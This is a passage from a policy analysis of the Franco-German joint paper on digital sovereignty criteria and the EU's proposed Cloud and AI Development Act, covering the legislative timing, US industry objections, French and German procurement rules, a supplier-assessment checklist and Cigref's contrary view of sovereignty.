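The joint paper appeared two weeks after CADA, so the finished text could not have influenced the Commission's draft. The CNLL, the French free-software association, claims that the Commission weakened the draft in late May. If so, a strong joint position would have been most useful then, when BMDS officials were still discussing their dimensions with associations.

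The Commission's internal timetable makes late changes plausible. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, rejected the one for CADA in its second opinion. The responsible department resubmitted it on 30 April (Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026)). The Board approved the new version on 8 May but asked for further revisions before the department consulted the rest of the Commission. These included adding the costs of switching providers to the summary of costs and benefits.

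Other departments therefore had less than four weeks to comment before publication, and late May fell in the middle of that period. Changes are normal at this stage. The dates do not show whether any changes weakened the sovereignty rules, or who requested those changes.

Germany had also set out its views before the package, in a position paper that the Dutch paper refers to. The Commission could therefore already learn what Germany wanted before VivaTech, but it did not have a position that Germany shared with France.

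The Commission only proposes legislation, so its text can still change. On 17 June neither the Council nor the Parliament had adopted a position, and as of December negotiations between them have not begun. The Commission can also amend its proposal until the Council has acted. France and Germany wrote their paper for this stage, as its opening note on "upcoming discussions and legislative work" shows.

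Being late still puts the two governments at a disadvantage. Before 3 June, they had to convince the Commission. Now they need 13 other countries and a majority in the Parliament for every change, while anyone who prefers the existing text only has to prevent agreement on a new one. A seat criterion at level 2 would have been much easier to defend if it had been in the proposal from the start. The delay matters little for a definition that imposes no duties.

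The delay since June is harder to excuse than the original two weeks, because France and Germany have had time since the summer to turn their criteria into amendments. Other governments need a legal text to vote on, and the six-page statement of principles is not one.

### American objections

The American government was pressing the EU over its digital policy before CADA. EPRS, the European Parliament's research service, notes that the United States has pushed harder for the EU to weaken its digital rules. It cites a February 2025 directive in which President Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations that he considered unfair to American companies. Germany sells far more goods to the United States than France does, so such a threat matters more to the German government.

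The main objection to CADA is that it discriminates. EPRS reports that critics, mostly from outside the EU, worry about access to the European cloud market. Business associations representing companies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and other countries wrote to EU ministers on the eve of their June meeting. Their letter is the *Joint statement by international industry associations* (2026) from CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google. The associations said their members had long invested in the EU because they were confident in its openness.

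The charge is partly right, since two of CADA's conditions for recognising a country concern access to that country's own market rather than protecting European data. It is weaker for the conditions on data access and forced interruption, which concern powers a foreign government could use. Foreign providers could also still compete for the large share of public contracts that would need only level 1.

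The breadth of the coalition is awkward for France and Germany. Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom are all plausible trusted partners, and their companies might have had less reason to side with American companies if the joint paper had named these countries or set a clear test. Until "trusted partner" is defined, these companies have to assume that any rule against American providers could also exclude them.

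*Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research organisation, accepts that reducing dependence is a legitimate goal and welcomes CADA's focus on risk and public procurement. But it warns that the highest levels equate sovereignty with insulation from foreign law, ownership and supply chains. It argues that Europe cannot realistically achieve this insulation for the services it needs most, because they rely on foreign chips, frontier AI models, critical software and financing.

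This describes Europe's situation well. The Commission found that almost nobody could meet the top level of its own scoring system. The description goes too far as a criticism of CADA, because the assurance levels exclude hardware and AI models, and even level 3 allows foreign software under the provider's control. It applies better to the joint paper, which covers chips and AI models, although France and Germany let buyers offset a weakness in either with strengths elsewhere.

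American cloud companies are adapting their products. Slottner said in June that the companies were fully aware of European concerns and were looking for ways to keep data in Europe. LeMagIT's *CADA Act* (2026) says they are offering European customers more local control while trying to influence the law. It describes the draft as favourable to European competitors but says this advantage could disappear from the final text.

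The companies would get that outcome even if CADA passed, as long as level 2 stayed open to foreign-controlled providers and governments assigned few activities to level 3. The Commission's proposal already allows foreign-controlled providers at level 2. Each member state would decide which activities to assign to level 3, though the Commission could correct its decision.

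## How administrations and companies can use the criteria now

Public buyers and companies can use the criteria without waiting for CADA. An authority can include them in its own purchases as far as procurement law allows, and a company can use them to examine its suppliers. The joint paper is not legally binding, so using the criteria is voluntary. Fermigier, of the French free-software association CNLL, hopes ministries that have endorsed the criteria will find it politically awkward to ignore them when they buy.

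### The Forum for the Future

France and Germany also promised practical help. On the day they published the paper, Wildberger and Le Hénanff relaunched the Franco-German Forum for the Future (Deutsch-Französisches Zukunftswerk). According to BMDS's *Franco-German Forum for the Future* (2026), the two digital ministries coordinate it, and companies, researchers and policy officers from both countries take part. The Forum goes back to the Aachen Treaty of January 2019, and the governments decided in August 2025 to realign it with digital policy. Its aims include helping to carry out Franco-German Ministerial Council decisions and acting as a driving force at EU level.

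The Forum's first task is to produce a catalogue of sovereign alternatives for buyers of digital products. The joint paper leaves open which products count as sovereign, so the catalogue's editors will have to decide whether to include S3NS, the French operator of Google's cloud technology, and whether to accept Canadian or Norwegian suppliers. If they publish their reasons, buyers could learn more about what "trusted partner" means from the catalogue than from the paper.

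BMDS describes the second task in two ways. On the Forum's page, it is a "compatible methodology" for measuring what digital dependencies cost businesses. In the press release, it is a joint framework for assessing Europe's critical dependencies. The first would produce a sum of money, like the Asterès study, and the second a list of suppliers that Europe cannot do without. The results could differ a lot, because a free software component can halt a factory, while an expensive office suite may be fairly easy to replace.

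The ministers planned an initial event on the second task for 18 June with the European Network for Technological Resilience & Sovereignty. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a catalogue or a method, though work may be under way privately.

France has meanwhile begun on its own. In January, Le Hénanff and Clément Beaune, the High Commissioner for Strategy and Planning, set up an observatory of digital sovereignty. The observatory then sent companies a long questionnaire about their dependencies, as the Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan's *Observatoire de la souveraineté numérique* (2026) announced on 13 May. The observatory's plan, a document with the same title, has an annex of criteria for classifying products. The Forum could save time by starting from these criteria, but Germany would then have to accept a French classification or negotiate a new one.

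### French ministries have their own criteria

French ministries have had instructions on sovereignty in IT purchases since February 2026, four months before the joint paper. The instructions are in a circular signed by the prime minister, which covers about 4.5 billion euros of purchases a year. Le Monde Informatique's *La souveraineté devient un critère dans les achats IT de l'Etat* describes the procedure. A state service first looks for an existing solution in the public sector, then for one on the market, and only then commissions its own. When it chooses a market product, sovereignty is the first criterion, ahead of performance, security and cost.

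The economy ministry divides sovereignty into three parts. Each has a counterpart in the joint paper, which a French buyer could use to fill in the detail:

| Part of sovereignty in the circular | Closest dimension of the joint paper | What a buyer could take from the joint paper |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity from extraterritorial law | 1 and 4 | Questions about headquarters, ownership shares and legal dependencies |
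| Ability to replace a component | 5 | SBOM, exit concept, several vendors |
| Command of key technologies | 2 | Enough skilled staff to buy, develop and run the system |

The economic dimension has no counterpart in the circular, which contains no explicit European preference, although Le Hénanff publicly argues for one. A ministry that awarded points for jobs in the EU would therefore go beyond its instructions.

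The circular's main weakness is that it has no scale, so each buyer decides how much weight to give sovereignty. The joint paper cannot fix this because it has no scores or thresholds.

Supervision is also weak. Under a 2019 decree, only development projects above 9 million euros need a prior opinion from Dinum, the state's central IT department. Many ministries avoid this review or go through it afterwards, and it does not cover off-the-shelf products. Stéphanie Schaer, the head of Dinum, told a Senate inquiry that after a scandal over the education ministry's renewal of its Microsoft licences, all ministries had been asked by letter to submit those purchases too. According to Le Monde Informatique, this wider role depends on a long-awaited revision of the decree.

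France is not known to have changed the circular in response to the joint paper. For now it keeps its own criteria, along with the stricter SREN law for sensitive state data.

### Germany's platform and its IT Planning Council

Fermigier says the criteria could take effect in Germany through the IT Planning Council and the Deutschland-Stack, a common technology platform the federal government is developing for public administration. Neither is known to have adopted them.

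If many authorities use the same platform, one decision to demand an SBOM and a tested replacement for each component covers them all. An authority that buys its own calendar program, by contrast, can reasonably find the criteria excessive for such a small purchase. Deciding at the platform level would also deal with the dependence that builds up across many individually harmless purchases, a problem Warso and Irion think CADA overlooks.

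The joint paper's criteria are harder for the IT Planning Council to adopt, because the council already has its own definition and no state government helped write the paper. If the council adopted the criteria in full, the states would also have to accept an economic test that their own goals don't include.

France has a similar problem with its local authorities. Henri d'Agrain, the head of Cigref, told deputies at a hearing that public bodies have to pool their orders to change the market, but that local authorities' independence prevents this. He concluded that the money spreads over many capable suppliers and helps preserve the status quo (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 36*, 2026).

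The two governments could probably start soonest with office software. Their economic agenda of August 2025 promotes closer alignment between the French package La Suite numérique and the German openDesk, according to CADE's *France and Germany unite on digital sovereignty, AI, quantum and cloud technologies* (2025). If both packages used the same open formats and interfaces, each could serve as a fallback for the other, in line with the fifth dimension's recommendation.

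It is uncertain whether the German government will follow through. When its digital summit opened on 2 November, Bergt (2026), in *Ergebnisse des letzten Digitalgipfels*, reported criticism of how the government had carried out the previous year's promise to become less dependent on the United States.

### Using the paper as a checklist

France and Germany call the criteria a possible "toolbox" for companies but do not suggest an order for applying them. The five steps below are one workable order for both authorities and companies. They use an invented bus company as an example.

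1. List the services and what each one runs on. The company writes down its dispatch software, ticket shop, payroll and website, and then the cloud service and database underneath each. Invoices are a good place to start, but they miss free components, which an SBOM would show.
2. Rank the services by harm, once for an outage and once for a foreign demand for data. Dispatch comes first for outages, because the buses stop within hours, but a foreign authority would learn little from it. Payroll is the reverse: a few days without it are bearable, but it contains every employee's bank details. The governments want requirements to rise with risk but offer no scale for measuring it.
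3. Ask the suppliers of the highest-ranked services where their top-holding company has its headquarters, who owns shares in them and their subcontractors, and how they depend on third countries. Suppliers may withhold business secrets, and the paper has no advice for a small customer whose large supplier simply does not reply. The company can at least make disclosure a condition of its next contract.
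4. Test the exit plan by loading a copy of the data into another product and timing it. If the company can dispatch buses on paper for two days and a switch takes five months, it needs an emergency system as well as an exit plan. The paper recommends exit concepts but not that anyone test them.
5. Record what nobody could answer, with a person responsible and a date for asking again. If the dispatch supplier does not know who maintains one of its components, a middling score would hide the problem.

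The end date of the contract matters in the fourth step. D'Agrain testified that large organisations need three to five years to leave VMware. If the contract runs out during that time, they have to renew it on the supplier's new terms. A company with four years of migration ahead and two years left on its contract can therefore expect at least one more price negotiation from a weak position. Switching supplier may also gain it little, since some companies that considered moving from VMware to Citrix found similar lock-in there.

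The governments also do not specify who should verify suppliers' answers, how often to repeat the assessment, or what to do if every product on the market fails. A company can skip the criteria that describe Europe as a whole.

Banks already have to do much of this. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial companies to keep a register of their IT contracts and to plan their exit from services that support critical functions. Other companies can use the Digital Resilience Index, which a non-profit association launched in January 2026. The association wants to extend it across Europe, according to Caisse des Dépôts (2026). Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Un référentiel pour cartographier les dépendances numériques critiques* found that, a few months after the launch, the index had changed how companies identify critical dependencies more than it had changed their technology.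 The Franco-German checklist would probably have a similar effect, at least in its first year.

### Does sovereignty concern companies at all?

The joint paper names private organisations among the holders of digital sovereignty. Five days after its publication, the joint assembly of the French and German parliaments adopted a resolution that instead describes digital sovereignty as Europe's capacity to shape its own digital transformation (Deutsch-Französische Parlamentarische Versammlung, *Impulsions franco-allemandes pour le renforcement de la souveraineté numérique de l'Europe*, 2026).

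Cigref holds that sovereignty belongs only to the state. Fermigier quotes a Cigref note to this effect, and d'Agrain defended the position at the hearing on 30 April, citing the dictionary of the Académie française and a 2024 report by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. In his account, governments and EU institutions make sovereignty policy through regulation, investment, public purchasing and industrial policy, while companies look after their own resilience (their ability to absorb shocks) based on their own risks.

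D'Agrain testified seven weeks before the joint paper came out, so he was not reacting to it. The only account of Cigref's reaction to the paper still comes from Fermigier, who opposes Cigref in this dispute.

Despite Cigref's position, its members do address the problem. D'Agrain said that most large organisations now have a strategy for keeping their most sensitive data on their own infrastructure. Cigref takes its definition of resilience from DORA and has suggested it to the makers of the Digital Resilience Index. It covers eight areas, including dependencies, critical skills and the quality of IT systems' design. A company that worked through these areas would carry out much of the checklist, even if it called its aim resilience rather than sovereignty.

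His strongest argument is that a company will not leave a working product unless it gains something, such as better security or higher productivity. Using a second cloud provider alongside the first means training staff on both, and far fewer people on the job market know the European platforms. He gave the example of a French company that does more than half its business in the United States, partly for federal agencies, and would lose an essential part of its market if it gave up Microsoft.

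Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, saw a vicious circle in this. Companies wait for the state to create European suppliers, but suppliers that grow with public money may go bankrupt or be sold if private customers do not buy from them.

D'Agrain's own figures support her argument. He estimated that Cigref's members spend nearly 100 billion euros a year on IT worldwide, while the French state spends a little over 4 billion. He concluded that public purchasing has limited influence, which makes it harder to leave sovereignty to the state alone.

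A company can attend to its resilience and still overlook its exposure to foreign law. At a hearing with two ministers on 20 May, the committee of inquiry observed that operators of vital importance still depend heavily on American clouds. One possible reason, according to the Assemblée nationale record, is that cybersecurity takes priority over sovereignty as a criterion.

The two sides are therefore further apart on some criteria than on others. A company has its own reasons to ask who can demand its data and how quickly it could leave a supplier. It has much less reason to pay extra for a supplier that creates jobs in the EU, because others get most of the benefit. Cigref is right to look to governments on that point, because they can change the incentives.

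Many companies say they care about origin anyway. In a survey of 700 decision-makers in four countries, 61% of French and 59% of German respondents considered a product's European origin important, according to *Souveraineté numérique* (Essirart, 2026). The research firm Xerfi conducted the survey for Namirial, an Italian company that sells digital signature services and profits from such a preference. Respondents also did not have to say how much more they would pay. But people within companies still struggle to agree on what digital sovereignty means, LeMagIT reported on 4 December 2026 in *En Europe, la souveraineté numérique reste un dilemme*.

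Cigref's request to the EU is close to part of the joint paper. D'Agrain asked for a European cloud certificate with optional labels, some of which would guarantee protection from foreign law. He said the current mix of national schemes, like a railway whose gauge changes at every border, drives large companies to the uniform American platforms. If a service had such a label, a company could complete much of the checklist's third step by checking the certificate.
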